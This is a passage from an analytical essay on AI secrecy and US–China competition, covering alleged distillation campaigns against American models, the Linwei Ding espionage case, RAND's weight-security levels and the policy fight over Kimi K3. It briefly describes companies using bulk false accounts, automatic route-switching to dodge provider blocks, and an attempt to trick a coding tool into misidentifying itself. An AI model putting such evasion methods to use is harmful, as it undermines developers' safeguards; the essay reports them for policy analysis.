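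The agencies are more specific than Kratsios was. They list the American models that each company allegedly copied and often the skills it wanted. They allege, for example, that Moonshot used data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, and that MiniMax tried to trick Anthropic's coding tool into identifying as a MiniMax product. They also describe how companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk, shared them among teams of developers, and switched automatically to another route when an American provider blocked one.

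But the agencies published no logs or samples, and some of the details are inconsistent. They write that DeepSeek distilled a dozen models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its V3 and R1 models. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before most of the listed models existed. Two of them, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out after that period, in August and September 2025. DeepSeek kept updating both of its models, so the agencies may have meant later versions and got the end of the period wrong. The list for Moonshot also includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released under a permissive licence, so Moonshot would not have needed a false account to use it.

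These slips don't undermine the main accusation, which agrees with what Anthropic, OpenAI and the Chinese papers had already indicated, but they suggest that nobody checked the lists very carefully. The agencies also work with the American companies and may have got much of their evidence from them, so it is unclear how independent that evidence is.

### Insiders

The clearest case of insider theft is that of Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer. Between May 2022 and April 2023, Ding copied confidential files into the notes application on his work laptop, converted them to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. The US Justice Department said he took more than two thousand pages. The files described the design of Google's AI chips, the software that lets the chips communicate, and the systems that coordinate thousands of them in a supercomputer.

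While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and founded another. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. Prosecutors indicted him in March 2024, and in January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. His lawyers had argued that documents open to thousands of Google employees couldn't be trade secrets.

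A court tested this evidence, unlike the evidence for any distillation claim. Economic espionage requires an intention to benefit a foreign government, but prosecutors don't have to show that the government received anything useful. Ding took information about the machines that train models, not model weights, and no public evidence shows that a Chinese developer trained a better model because of him. The case may be better evidence of weak security at Google, one of the world's most experienced technology companies, where he uploaded files for nearly a year before anyone stopped him.

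The best-known later case at a frontier developer does not involve a Chinese recipient. In August 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, alleging that he had copied secrets about its Grok models before leaving for a job at OpenAI. American rivals also have reasons to want each other's secrets, and an engineer with access can take them regardless of who eventually benefits.

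### Stolen weights

As of December 2026, no American frontier developer has publicly confirmed the theft of a closed model's weights, by China or anyone else. Weights have leaked in less serious ways. In March 2023, someone posted Meta's LLaMA model online about a week after Meta began sharing it with approved researchers. In January 2024, an employee of one of the French company Mistral's customers leaked an older Mistral model.

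In early 2023 a hacker broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details from employees' discussions about the company's technology. No one has reported that the hacker reached the model weights. OpenAI told its staff and board that April but did not tell the public or the FBI, because it believed the hacker was a private individual and had taken no customer data. The *New York Times* made the breach public in July 2024.

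The lack of a confirmed theft is weak evidence that none has happened. A state intelligence service would try to leave no traces and would run the model privately, where outsiders couldn't recognise it. A developer that noticed a theft would have commercial reasons to keep quiet, and the government might classify what it knew. If someone starts with a 50% estimate that China has stolen a frontier model's weights, and thinks one in five such thefts would have become public by now, the lack of a confirmed case should lower that estimate only to about 44%.

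Secrecy could explain a lack of evidence that model weights were stolen, but it isn't evidence that the theft happened. The distillation campaigns are slight evidence against it. A company that had the weights of Claude Opus 4.6 could run the model on its own machines and record its reasoning directly, so it would have little need to send millions of questions through false accounts. Alibaba's alleged campaign against that model therefore suggests that Alibaba didn't have the weights, though a Chinese intelligence service might have had them and chosen not to share them.

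The usual standard for judging how well American developers could resist a serious attempt at theft comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a May 2024 report by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, a research institute that does much of its work for the US government. The report identifies 38 ways to attack, from bribing staff to tampering with hardware, and defines five security levels by the attacker each should defeat. A developer at level 1 can stop an amateur with a budget of up to $1,000. Level 3 is meant to stop criminal gangs and malicious insiders, and level 4 a routine operation by a leading state service, with perhaps a hundred people and $10 million. Level 5 is meant to stop a state that makes the theft a top priority, with perhaps a thousand people and $1 billion. The RAND team judged level 5 impossible at the time and thought developers would probably need help from national security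 agencies to reach it.

Developers have improved their defences since then. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stricter security with Claude Opus 4. It required two people to approve certain kinds of access and limited how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. These speed limits work because weights, though small enough to fit on a portable drive, are large for a covert transfer. If a developer capped outgoing traffic at one megabyte per second, a thief would need about a month to extract a 2.8-terabyte model, which would give defenders a fair chance to notice. But Anthropic said that these protections did not cover sophisticated state attackers, which places them below RAND's level 4. Google DeepMind adopted RAND's levels only as targets to work towards.

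No leading developer has publicly claimed to have reached level 5. In a June 2026 directive, the president told agencies to help guard frontier models and data centers from foreign adversaries (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*). Anthropic gave security as one reason for postponing its next model that November. So neither the White House nor Anthropic was treating the problem as solved. Developers don't publish the details of their defences, so outsiders can't say exactly where on the scale they are.

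### What distillation transfers

*How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert's response in Interconnects to Anthropic's February disclosure, explains how much a copier can learn from another model's answers. Lambert is a researcher who worked on the American open model Olmo 3.

The original technique, which Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described in 2015, copies the probabilities behind a model's answers. A language model chooses each word by giving every word in its vocabulary a probability. If the teacher gives word *w* the probability p(w) and the student gives it q(w), training adjusts the student to minimise −Σ p(w) log q(w), which is smallest when the two sets of probabilities match. A customer of a paid interface generally sees only the word *y* that the teacher chose, so the copier trains the student to minimise −log q(y). Because the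 teacher chooses *y* with probability p(y), the average of −log q(y) over many answers approaches −Σ p(w) log q(w). But the copier needs many more answers to learn as much, which is one reason the campaigns are so large.

Distillation works best on skills that the student model's developer hasn't yet learned to train. Lambert writes that if a company lacks its own methods for teaching a model to use software tools, for example, a batch of answers from the leading model can produce a very large improvement. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation also appeals to developers because a team can run an expensive query once, keep the good answers and reuse them.

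The student's developer still has to do most of the engineering. It must first pretrain a capable model on its own chips. It also has to choose which answers to keep, and Lambert says researchers have often found that training on a particular teacher's answers unexpectedly made the student worse. American companies hide most of their models' reasoning, so a copier has to find a way to extract it or train without it.

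Reinforcement learning, now an essential stage in training the best models, is especially hard to copy. The model attempts tasks, receives a score for each attempt, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. It has to make the attempts itself, because the training corrects its particular mistakes. Generating the attempts uses most of the computing power, and Lambert points out that another company's model can't supply them.

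Reinforcement learning reduces what a copier can take from a stronger model but doesn't eliminate it. Anthropic reported that copiers used Claude to generate tens of thousands of practice tasks, and that DeepSeek had it grade answers against a list of criteria. Lambert doubts that DeepSeek did this during a live training run, because DeepSeek had spread its access over so many accounts. But a developer could use a stronger model's grades to train its own grader.

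A copier also has to wait until the American model is on sale, so distillation is better suited to catching up than to overtaking. Lambert warns against treating this as a fixed rule. Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was once better than the larger Claude Opus, and he thinks this was largely because Anthropic had trained it on the outputs of unfinished versions of Opus. A model trained on another's outputs can sometimes surpass it, though in this case Anthropic had developed both models.

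### How much of China's progress it explains

Kratsios conceded in the April memorandum that covertly distilled models "do not replicate the full performance of the original", as Defense One (2026) reported. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), he also argued that the models' abilities may not hold up over time. Five months later, the NSA, CISA and FBI called distillation the "critical core" of the six companies' development. Both statements can be true, because a company can depend on a method that produces an inferior copy, but the agencies' statement sounds much more worrying.

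The agencies base their conclusion on the campaigns' scale and sophistication, which they say "indicate" that distillation is the core. They are inferring how much the copying helped the companies from how much the companies copied. They do not compare a model trained with the distilled data to one trained without it. That comparison would be the natural test, but only the Chinese developers could run it.

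Lambert called quantity "a pretty crude way to measure impact". Assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, he estimated that the February campaigns yielded 150 to 400 billion tokens; MiniMax and Moonshot took nearly all of them. Olmo 3 was trained on about 20 billion tokens of worked examples after pretraining, and he considered ten times as many quite reasonable. He therefore thought the data could meaningfully improve a model. But he wouldn't call distillation a crucial factor in the Chinese companies' abilities, and he expected DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges to have a negligible effect.

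He was writing in February, before Anthropic disclosed the larger campaigns. On his assumption, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would amount to between 1.5 and 3.8 trillion tokens, far more than he had in mind. That is hard to reconcile with the agencies' figure, which was only "billions of tokens" from all six companies. Perhaps the Alibaba exchanges were short, or the agencies were being imprecise. Nobody can calculate from the published numbers how much text the companies took, let alone how much it improved their models.

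People with inside knowledge disagree too. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' operations said it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All of them have reasons to favor the view they gave, as does Anthropic, which supports export controls on chips and used its February disclosure to argue for them. Anthropic said that if Chinese progress depends on American models, that progress doesn't show the controls have failed.

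The timing of China's progress fits poorly with the official's view. Using Epoch AI's index, SCSP puts the gap between the two countries' best models at about 26 points in September 2023, 3 in January 2025 and 9 in November 2025. Most of the narrowing thus came before or just as the campaigns in the agencies' advisory began, and the gap then widened during a year in which the agencies allege extensive copying. Chinese developers may have been distilling earlier without anyone reporting it, and the gap might have widened more if they hadn't run these campaigns. SCSP also warns that the benchmarks can't show how much of the progress came from Chinese engineering and how much from distillation. Still, if distillation were the main cause, one would expect the gap to have closed fastest when distillation was most extensive.

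The best test so far began when American companies made copying harder. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the data copiers harvested by around 90 to 99 percent. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) attributed the fall to restrictions on access to Claude's reasoning. Anthropic can count only the copying it detects, so the real fall would be smaller than reported if copiers had switched to methods that are harder to detect.

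Safeguards against distillation do seem to have affected Chinese developers. Z.ai planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November and missed the date. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) quotes a person familiar with the matter who blamed the delay partly on increasingly effective safeguards. This is a single anonymous source, but evidence of what happens when a developer loses access is rare, and this account is hard to reconcile with the idea that distillation contributes nothing.

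The delay so far looks modest. Z.ai had still hoped to finish GLM-5.5 by the end of the year, about a month late, and meanwhile released GLM-5.4, an improved version built on an existing model. It may have trained GLM-5.4 partly on answers it had already collected. If so, the full effect of the safeguards would come later. The same person thought that new American restrictions on Chinese companies' use of chips in overseas data centers could delay GLM-5.5 until the first quarter of 2027 or beyond. Moonshot expected that losing all its overseas computing power would lengthen the time between its major releases from six months to a year or more.

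## The claim that AI secrets cannot be kept

If safeguards can slow distillation, guarding weights and research might also be worthwhile. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz both doubt this because they think Chinese spies can get whatever American labs try to hide. Both cite this as a reason to favour open models.

### Andreessen's exchange with Vinod Khosla

The Swiss cheese remark came out of a quarrel about Elon Musk's new lawsuit against OpenAI, which accused the company of abandoning its founding mission, partly by no longer publishing its work. Vinod Khosla, whose venture firm had invested $50 million in OpenAI in 2019, called such lawsuits a distraction, and Andreessen accused him of "lobbying to ban open source". On 2 March 2024 Khosla replied, "Would you open source the Manhattan Project?" He thought AI was even more serious for national security and described a "tech economic war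 with China" that America had to win, as Confino (2024) reported in *Elon Musk, Marc Andreessen, and other tech billionaires bicker*.

Andreessen took up the analogy the next day. He assumed "for discussion" that AI in 2024 was like atomic technology in 1943 and that the danger was the Chinese Communist Party getting hold of it. A lab with such a secret, he wrote, would vet its staff rigorously, watch them constantly and post armed guards around hardened buildings. He saw nothing of the kind at OpenAI or any other American lab, and thought spies could simply bribe the cleaners to stick USB devices into laptops. His "own assumption" was that all the labs were "fully penetrated" and that China was getting "nightly downloads of all American AI research and code". The obvious conclusion, he wrote, was that "OpenAI must be immediately nationalized".

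He then replied to his own post: "Of course every part of this is absurd." AI "isn't nukes, it's math", he wrote. He argued that companies of any size and open-source developers should be free to pursue it, and that the government should not nationalize AI companies, either openly or in effect. But his firm, a16z, has since compared AI to nuclear weapons in a thought experiment about McBombalds, a private company that owns the atomic bomb and decides what the government may do with it.

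Musk agreed that a state could easily steal OpenAI's work. Khosla agreed too, and wanted the government to make labs guard their work. He wrote that national cyber protection should be "given and required" for all state-of-the-art AI. But he didn't want to slow that AI down, because he considered enemy states a far bigger danger. In March 2026 he was still saying that whoever wins the AI race will win global economic power and influence (Fortune, 2026).

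### How seriously Andreessen meant it

The post makes sense as a *reductio ad absurdum*. If AI were like the atomic bomb, the government would have to take over OpenAI, which would be ridiculous, so AI isn't like the bomb. The words "for discussion" and the follow-up post fit this reading. Hetzner reported that Andreessen largely meant to mock OpenAI's turn to closed development and people like Khosla, whom he called "AI authoritarians".

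But the argument only embarrasses Khosla if the labs' security really is bad, because he could have accepted the analogy if OpenAI had protected its work the way the army protected Los Alamos. Andreessen also stopped speaking hypothetically when he gave his "own assumption" about Chinese penetration. He had told much the same story a month earlier, when he had no analogy to ridicule. In Conversations with Tyler's *Marc Andreessen on AI and Dynamism* (2024), recorded on 30 January, he told the economist Tyler Cowen that a thief could hire the janitors to put a USB stick into a machine at three in the morning, and that software companies are "very easily penetrated".

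So Andreessen was probably joking about nationalization and serious about the poor security. The "nightly downloads" are harder to interpret. He had told Cowen only that theft was easy, and he named no incident either to Cowen or in the post. Three days after the post, the Justice Department announced its charges against the Google engineer Linwei Ding. That case supports Andreessen's claim that theft was easy, but it doesn't show that China was copying every lab's research each night.

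Later events don't fit his estimate very well either. Chinese models have continued to trail American ones by several months, though a country that reads all of America's AI research and code every night should be able to follow more closely. Perhaps Chinese intelligence kept the material from Chinese companies, or the companies lacked the chips to use it. In either case his estimate could be right, but stealing a secret would be much easier than profiting from it.

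### Horowitz and the Manhattan Project

Horowitz told an audience at Columbia Business School that secrecy can't secure the American lead in AI, since even the Manhattan Project couldn't prevent espionage. He argued that restricting AI research only slows American innovation, and he wants the United States to compete as an open society where "everybody can contribute".

Horowitz returned to the subject in February 2026, when he described a meeting at the Biden White House in *A Conversation with Ben Horowitz* (AWG, 2026). He had objected at the meeting that restricting AI models meant outlawing mathematics, and an official had answered that the government had done the same to nuclear physics in the 1940s. "It didn't work, right?" Horowitz said in the interview. He said the Russians got the bomb anyway, including "the exact trigger mechanism".

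He is right about the theft. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, which it copied closely for its first bomb. But it didn't test that bomb until August 1949, largely because it first had to find uranium and build reactors to make plutonium. Historians often estimate that spying saved it a year or two. If so, better secrecy would have prolonged the American monopoly on the bomb by that much.

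Leopold Aschenbrenner draws the opposite lesson from the same period in Situational Awareness. In 1940 Leo Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish measurements showing that graphite could work in a nuclear reactor. The German physicist Walther Bothe then measured graphite wrongly and had no published result to check against. The German programme turned to heavy water, which Aschenbrenner thinks doomed it. Some historians doubt that the mistake mattered so much, because another German physicist traced it to impurities and the army judged pure graphite too expensive. Whatever effect the secrecy had, it lasted for the few years in which it could be useful.

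Horowitz's firm, a16z, gives another reason for his pessimism in *Ben Horowitz* (2026), a short summary of his views on open-source AI. It calls secrecy a "delusion" because so many Google and OpenAI staff are Chinese nationals. The wording is the firm's, and Horowitz may have put it more carefully. The firm also blames Biden's policy for locking American innovation "behind walls", but OpenAI had stopped publishing its best models before Biden took office, and in July 2024 an agency of Biden's Commerce Department advised against restricting open weights.

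Nationality is poor evidence that a person will steal. Ding is a Chinese national, but so are thousands of AI researchers in America who have not been accused of theft. The known Soviet spies at Los Alamos were Americans, apart from Fuchs, a German who had become a British subject. In 2022 the Justice Department ended its China Initiative, a programme against Chinese economic espionage, after complaints that it cast suspicion on scientists of Chinese descent. Suspicion can also backfire. The United States accused the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen of communist sympathies and deported him in 1955, and he later led China's missile programme.

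The government still bases restrictions on nationality. In 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a private letter that restricted access to a model from other countries and by foreign nationals in the United States, as the policy analyst Chris McGuire explained on ChinaTalk. People can also raise the objection too quickly. Aschenbrenner has said that after he wrote a memo about security at OpenAI, someone in human resources told him it was racist to worry about Chinese espionage.

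Horowitz's argument is stronger if it rests on coercion. Chinese law obliges citizens to assist the intelligence services, and officials can threaten an employee's relatives in China. This gives labs a reason to support employees who come under pressure and to limit how many people can reach each secret. If each of 1,000 people independently had a 0.1% chance of leaking a secret in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. With 50 people, it would be 5%. The 0.1% is only an illustration. Spies would concentrate on the 50, but a lab could also protect 50 people much better than 1,000.

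### Openness as a form of security

When Cowen asked why open-source AI matters for national security, Andreessen said that software companies used to hide their source code so that attackers couldn't find its flaws. But the flaws were still there, and a thief who got the code had "a complete index of all the problems". He thinks it is much safer to publish the code, let many people look for mistakes, and design the program so that it stays secure even when attackers know how it works.

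Most security engineers would agree that openness can make encryption software safer. The cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote in 1883 that a cipher should remain safe even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. But somebody still has to keep the key secret, and a closed model's weights are more like the key than the cipher, because they are what a thief is after. Publishing the design of a security system may lead to better security, but that is no reason to publish the weights it protects.

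Weights also benefit less than code from public inspection. Nobody can find a flaw by reading trillions of numbers the way a programmer can by reading code, and a developer can't repair copies that other people have downloaded. Releasing weights still has some benefit, because outside researchers discover weaknesses by testing open models. Withers (2024) wrote in *Response to NTIA Request for Comment* that open-weight models have some of the benefits of open-source software, with important distinctions. Andreessen's argument is a good reason to publish the software that guards the weights.

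### From easy theft to open models

To conclude from weak security that closing a model gains nothing, one must also assume that China steals whatever the labs hide, soon after they make it, and that it can use a stolen copy about as well as a published one. Secrecy would then slow American researchers and leave the open market to Chinese models without holding China back. Horowitz comes close to arguing this.

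In his posts to Khosla, Andreessen defended the weaker claim that developers should be free to publish their models. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, added that nobody was asking to ban closed AI models, but some people were lobbying to ban or limit open ones. A person can agree with both of them and still want OpenAI to keep its weights secret. a16z doesn't seem to think all protection is futile. It signed Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a 2026 open letter which accepts that unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models "raise legitimate concerns" and proposes targeted legal and commercial remedies.

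Theft by an intelligence service is also less damaging than publication. Every Chinese company can get a published model at no cost or risk, and so can Russia, North Korea and any criminal with enough computing power. A theft costs money, may expose the agents involved, and benefits only the thief and those the thief chooses to share with.

Security that often fails can still protect much of a lead. Suppose that Chinese developers would trail by seven months if they stole nothing, and that thieves copy the best American model at random times, once every *T* months on average. If China can use the stolen model immediately, it trails by seven months or by the time since the last theft, whichever is shorter. The average lead is then *T*(1 − e^(−7/*T*)) months. Nightly thefts would reduce it to about a day and monthly thefts to about a month, but yearly thefts would leave 5.3 months, about three-quarters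 of the lead under perfect security. The true figure would be somewhat lower, since a stolen model would also help China develop its own.

Better security also increases the resources each theft requires, as RAND's security levels assume. Even a large intelligence service has a limited number of skilled people, and it may lose an undisclosed software flaw or a well-placed agent each time it uses one. Needing more resources for each theft would force it to choose its targets, and would keep out smaller states and criminals altogether.

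A lab can save effort by concentrating its security on its newest model, because older ones soon lose their value. But the newest model is hard to protect because it is usually the one customers want, so the lab has to keep copies of it on servers in many data centers. This approach also wouldn't protect research ideas, which may stay useful through many generations of models and which employees can memorize and take with them.

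### Why Aschenbrenner wants to lock down the labs

Aschenbrenner quotes the Swiss cheese post with approval. In 2024 he wrote that thousands of people had access to the labs' most important secrets, with almost no background checks, and that a spy could learn a lot by going to San Francisco parties or looking through office windows. He concluded that the labs had to tighten their security at once.

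He thought stealing GPT-4's weights would do little for China, but stealing a model able to automate AI research could wipe out the American lead. Because adequate protection takes years to build, he wanted labs to start well before they had such a model. He worried even more about algorithmic secrets, his term for the methods for training better models, because the labs were already inventing the ones that would matter.

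He thinks these secrets can be protected because perhaps only dozens of people need to know the details of any one breakthrough, and a lab can vet and monitor that many. He notes that trading firms such as Jane Street keep secrets that an employee could give away in an hour's conversation. Jane Street is an awkward example, because in April 2024 it sued a rival firm, alleging that two former traders had taken a valuable strategy with them. Many trading firms also have agreements that delay employees from joining competitors, but California law generally voids such agreements. Still, most of these firms stay profitable for years on methods that their rivals want.

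Aschenbrenner doesn't think companies can hold off a determined state by themselves. A security expert estimated that even after a private crash programme, China could probably still steal the weights if that were its top priority, and that getting the chance of theft below 10% would require "more or less, a government project". This is close to the conclusion Andreessen called absurd. Aschenbrenner writes that until then, labs only have to stay ahead of China's actual effort, which he thought was still well below its maximum.

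Aschenbrenner discusses a case where security slows research by 10%, and argues that keeping a lead at 90% speed is better than running at full speed and having no lead because everything leaks. A 10% slowdown loses about 1.2 months of progress a year, so it would take nearly six years to use up a seven-month lead if Chinese developers kept up their pace. A 30% slowdown would use it up in less than two. Nobody has published a good estimate of how much security would actually slow research. A single lab that accepted the slowdown might also fall behind its American competitors, so each lab has a reason to do less on security even if all of them would prefer that everyone did more.

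The two men disagree mainly about what AI is. Andreessen sees it as an ordinary though very important technology whose critics are repeating an old moral panic, so he finds the idea of guarding it with soldiers ridiculous. Aschenbrenner expects it to become a decisive weapon. He therefore thinks that even a modest chance of keeping the secret justifies enormous expense, and that the lead also gives America time to make the technology safe.

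They also disagree about how quickly a rival could reinvent what it failed to steal. In The a16z Show's *Marc Andreessen's 2026 Outlook* (2026), Andreessen said that "once somebody proves that it's capable," others seem able to catch up without much difficulty, even with far fewer resources. A month later, in The a16z Show's *Marc Andreessen* (2026), he said that China finds a way to do in open source whatever the big American labs do. If he's right, secrecy achieves little even without theft.

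Recent history gives some support to the claim that AI secrets cannot be kept. In September 2024 OpenAI previewed o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and kept its methods secret. Four months later DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, and explained how it had trained the model. American officials allege that DeepSeek distilled OpenAI's models, but no public evidence shows that it stole the method. Aschenbrenner had expected American labs to be years ahead if they kept their secrets, which now looks too optimistic. Secrecy may still give them a lead of a few months, which matters a great deal to anyone who shares his view of the stakes.

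### The chips to use what is stolen

Stolen weights are useless without computers to run them. The machines for the most capable version of Kimi K3 cost several million dollars, so a government can easily afford to run a few copies, and an intelligence service might not need more than a few for hacking. Serving hundreds of millions of customers takes far more machines. Jordan Schneider, who runs ChinaTalk, thinks computing power will decide the race in the long run. He puts China's disadvantage in chip production at ten to twelve times, according to StationLM's *Jordan Schneider Thinks the Real AI Race Is About Compute, Not Models*.

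The chip shortage would also limit what China could gain from the theft Aschenbrenner fears most, in which it takes a model that can do AI research and uses it to build a better one. With a tenth of the chips, China could run about a tenth as many automated researchers. Aschenbrenner replies that China may be able to outbuild America because it can construct enormous power supplies more easily. So far, though, China has been shorter of advanced chips than of electricity.

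Stolen methods are especially valuable to a country with few chips. If America has ten times as many chips as China and its methods get three times as much out of each chip, its effective advantage is thirtyfold. If the methods leak, the advantage falls to tenfold. Aschenbrenner complains that the government imposes export controls that might triple Chinese developers' computing costs, while the labs leak methods that could offset the increase.

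Someone who is sure labs can't keep secrets therefore has good reason to care about chips, because China can smuggle them but can't download them. Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, warns in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber* against relying on chips too heavily. He argues that America's lead in computing power gives it time but doesn't make it safe, and that the lead will vanish unless the country builds enough energy capacity, enforces its rules and uses AI in government.

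China's shortage of chips is also less reassuring if the race is for users. Lohn (2026), a researcher at Georgetown University, told a congressional commission that China seems to be competing for reach with free models that are good enough for many purposes. Lohn also said that theft helps Chinese industry and undermines American markets. A Chinese company could publish a model based on stolen weights and let customers abroad run it on their own chips. It would risk being caught, since the American developer could examine the published weights and might recognise them. Stolen training methods would be much harder to trace.

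## Distillation and the dispute over Kimi K3

A company can distil a rival's model without spying or stealing files, so Andreessen's and Horowitz's doubts about secrecy don't settle what to do about distillation. Among the investors, David Sacks has said the most on the subject. Between January 2025 and July 2026, he changed his mind about whether distillation might be theft, but hardly at all about who should stop it.

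### Sacks on DeepSeek in 2025

On January 28, 2025, eight days after DeepSeek released its R1 model, Fox News asked Sacks whether intellectual property theft might explain the company's progress. "It's possible," he answered, according to *DeepSeek suspected of ripping off OpenAI models*. MRC Free Speech America (2025) quoted him as saying that a model trained by distillation can "suck the knowledge out of the parent model". In the same interview, he said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had done this to OpenAI's models.

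The evidence belonged to OpenAI, and Fortune noted that Sacks gave no details of it. He was repeating an American company's accusation against a Chinese competitor when the public had no way to check it. The only response he predicted was that American companies would protect themselves.

### July 2026

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on Thursday, July 16, and promised to publish the weights on July 27. Sacks wrote in a Friday post, "This is how you lose the AI race", and called the release "concerning" because a Chinese model had taken first place in a front-end coding ranking for the first time. He added that if America let its rules slow it down, other countries would ignore those rules. In a statement to Axios, he said the danger was "bureaucratic controls fueled by hysteria, fear, and companies seeking regulatory capture". Axios suggested that Sacks was responding to a proposal Anthropic had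 made five weeks earlier to let the government block frontier models that fail independent safety tests.

K3 was poor evidence that American rules had helped Moonshot. The approval system Sacks complained about was still a proposal. The government's only serious restriction on an American model came on June 12, when the Commerce Department directed Anthropic to suspend access to its most advanced systems, including Fable. Anthropic restored Fable on July 1. If Moonshot was copying Fable, as officials soon alleged, the suspension would have hindered it. Sacks had a better case about customers. In August, U.S. senators complained in the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) that the administration's unpredictable handling of American models gave businesses a reason to adopt Chinese open-weight models.

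Over the weekend Sacks criticised the American developers. "Woke lobotomized models are the enemy of American competitiveness," he wrote of Anthropic, according to *What will the White House do about China's new AI models* (Nusca, 2026). Sriram Krishnan, a former White House adviser on AI, was milder, praising a commentary by Bill Gurley that ended with a call to let the free market work.

On Wednesday, July 22, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote on X that "we have information" that Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop K3. He said the company had built an internal platform that could switch quickly between different ways of accessing American models to avoid detection. He also suggested that Moonshot had evaded the export controls on Nvidia's chips.

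Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already said the government could sanction Chinese developers if proof of copying emerged, according to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026). In a post that week, he wrote that sanctions and the Commerce Department's Entity List would both be "on the table" for covert, industrial-scale distillation that "cross[es] the line into IP theft". The Entity List names foreign organisations to which American companies can't send controlled goods or technology without a licence. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, thanked Kratsios and called illicit distillation "IP theft and industrial espionage". A spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington told Reuters the claims were "entirely unfounded".

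The administration wasn't an obvious ally for Anthropic. The Pentagon had blacklisted the company in February after it refused to give full access to its leading models, and the Commerce Department's suspension of Fable had ended only three weeks before. This makes it less likely that Kratsios was simply doing Anthropic a favour, although the White House had its own reasons to explain away a Chinese success.

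On the day of Kratsios's post, 179 start-ups wrote to the administration to oppose any ban on foreign open models, warning that a ban would kill hundreds of American companies. They organised through a new trade group, the Little Tech Association, which Weber and Renbarger called the Little Tech Alliance. According to The Next Web's *A Chinese model split Silicon Valley. Now the startups are fighting back*, the signatories included Y Combinator and the privacy company Proton, and they addressed their letters to President Trump, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and others.

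By July 24 Sacks had written on X that the "Kimi Panic needs to stop," according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump administration under pressure from all sides over Chinese AI surge* (2026). He said President Trump's light-touch approach was working and America would keep winning as long as it didn't sabotage itself with unnecessary rules.

Within one week, Sacks called K3 concerning and called the concern a panic. The two posts are compatible, since one can believe that America has a small lead and that regulation would waste it. But he drew the same conclusion from a Chinese success as from American strength, which suggests that K3 had little influence on that conclusion.

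He made his fullest argument on the *All-In* podcast, in an episode that StationLM's *The Fight Over Open Source AI, Anthropic's $1.5B Payout, NYC Socialists* (2026) dates to July 24. He said that labelling Chinese open models as tainted would "put a dagger through the heart of the entire American open source ecosystem", and that Anthropic wanted this because it "doesn't want to have the competition".

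Nvidia published its open letter the same day, with 25 signatories including Meta, Microsoft, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator. They asked the government to widen access to computing power, pay for shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not among the original signatories. OpenAI was backing the letter by July 28, when Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, asked whether the big developers were sincere. Willison (2026) wrote in *The Open Weight Revolution with Simon Willison* that by the end of the month almost every big name in AI had signed such letters, "with one notable exception", presumably Anthropic.

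Dario Amodei replied for Anthropic on July 27. In its public complaints, the company had already distinguished covert distillation from open models. In her answer to Kratsios, for example, Heck wrote about preventing Chinese firms from distilling American models and did not ask for a ban on using the results. Sacks and many of the start-ups believed that Anthropic really wanted such a ban.

China's Ministry of Commerce also rejected the American accusations. Its spokesperson said, in a translation CSET published as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, that they "lack any actual evidence" and amount to a double standard, because many American companies had themselves distilled Chinese models. The spokesperson also cited the American start-ups' letter in China's defence. The denial and the charge of a double standard are compatible, but a denial is less convincing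 from someone who sees nothing wrong with the act.

### Who disputed the theft and who disputed the remedy

Someone who opposes sanctions on Moonshot may doubt that it copied Fable, doubt that such copying is theft, or accept that it committed theft but think that sanctions would do more harm than good. Only the first two positions play down the theft.

Sacks called the allegations unproven, said that learning from a model's outputs is fundamentally different from stealing its weights, and argued that companies worried about distillation should improve their safeguards and enforce their terms of service. The last point is close to what he said in a 2025 interview, but in that interview he also called distillation possible theft and thought the evidence was good.

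Gurley wrote in the *Washington Post* that lobbyists wanted Washington to treat open models as a security threat when they were really "proper competition that should be welcomed". He can object to that remedy whether or not Moonshot used false accounts to build K3, although the phrase "proper competition" fits the company better if it built the model honestly.

In September, Garry Tan said that he "would do nothing" about distillation. He went further than Y Combinator, the company he runs, which had twice supported targeted action. It had joined the start-ups in asking for targeted safeguards instead of wide restrictions, according to The Standard's *Nearly 200 US startups urge Trump administration*. It had also signed Nvidia's letter, which asks for targeted legal and commercial measures against unlawful extraction.

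Andreessen Horowitz took the letter's position, which allows that some distillation may be wrongful. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told Axios that American companies should "absolutely" be free to use Chinese models. His remark also concerned the remedy, and Nvidia sells the chips those models run on.

Researchers raised the most detailed doubts about the facts. They asked how far Fable could explain K3, and someone who accepts their answer could still favour sanctions for the attempt.

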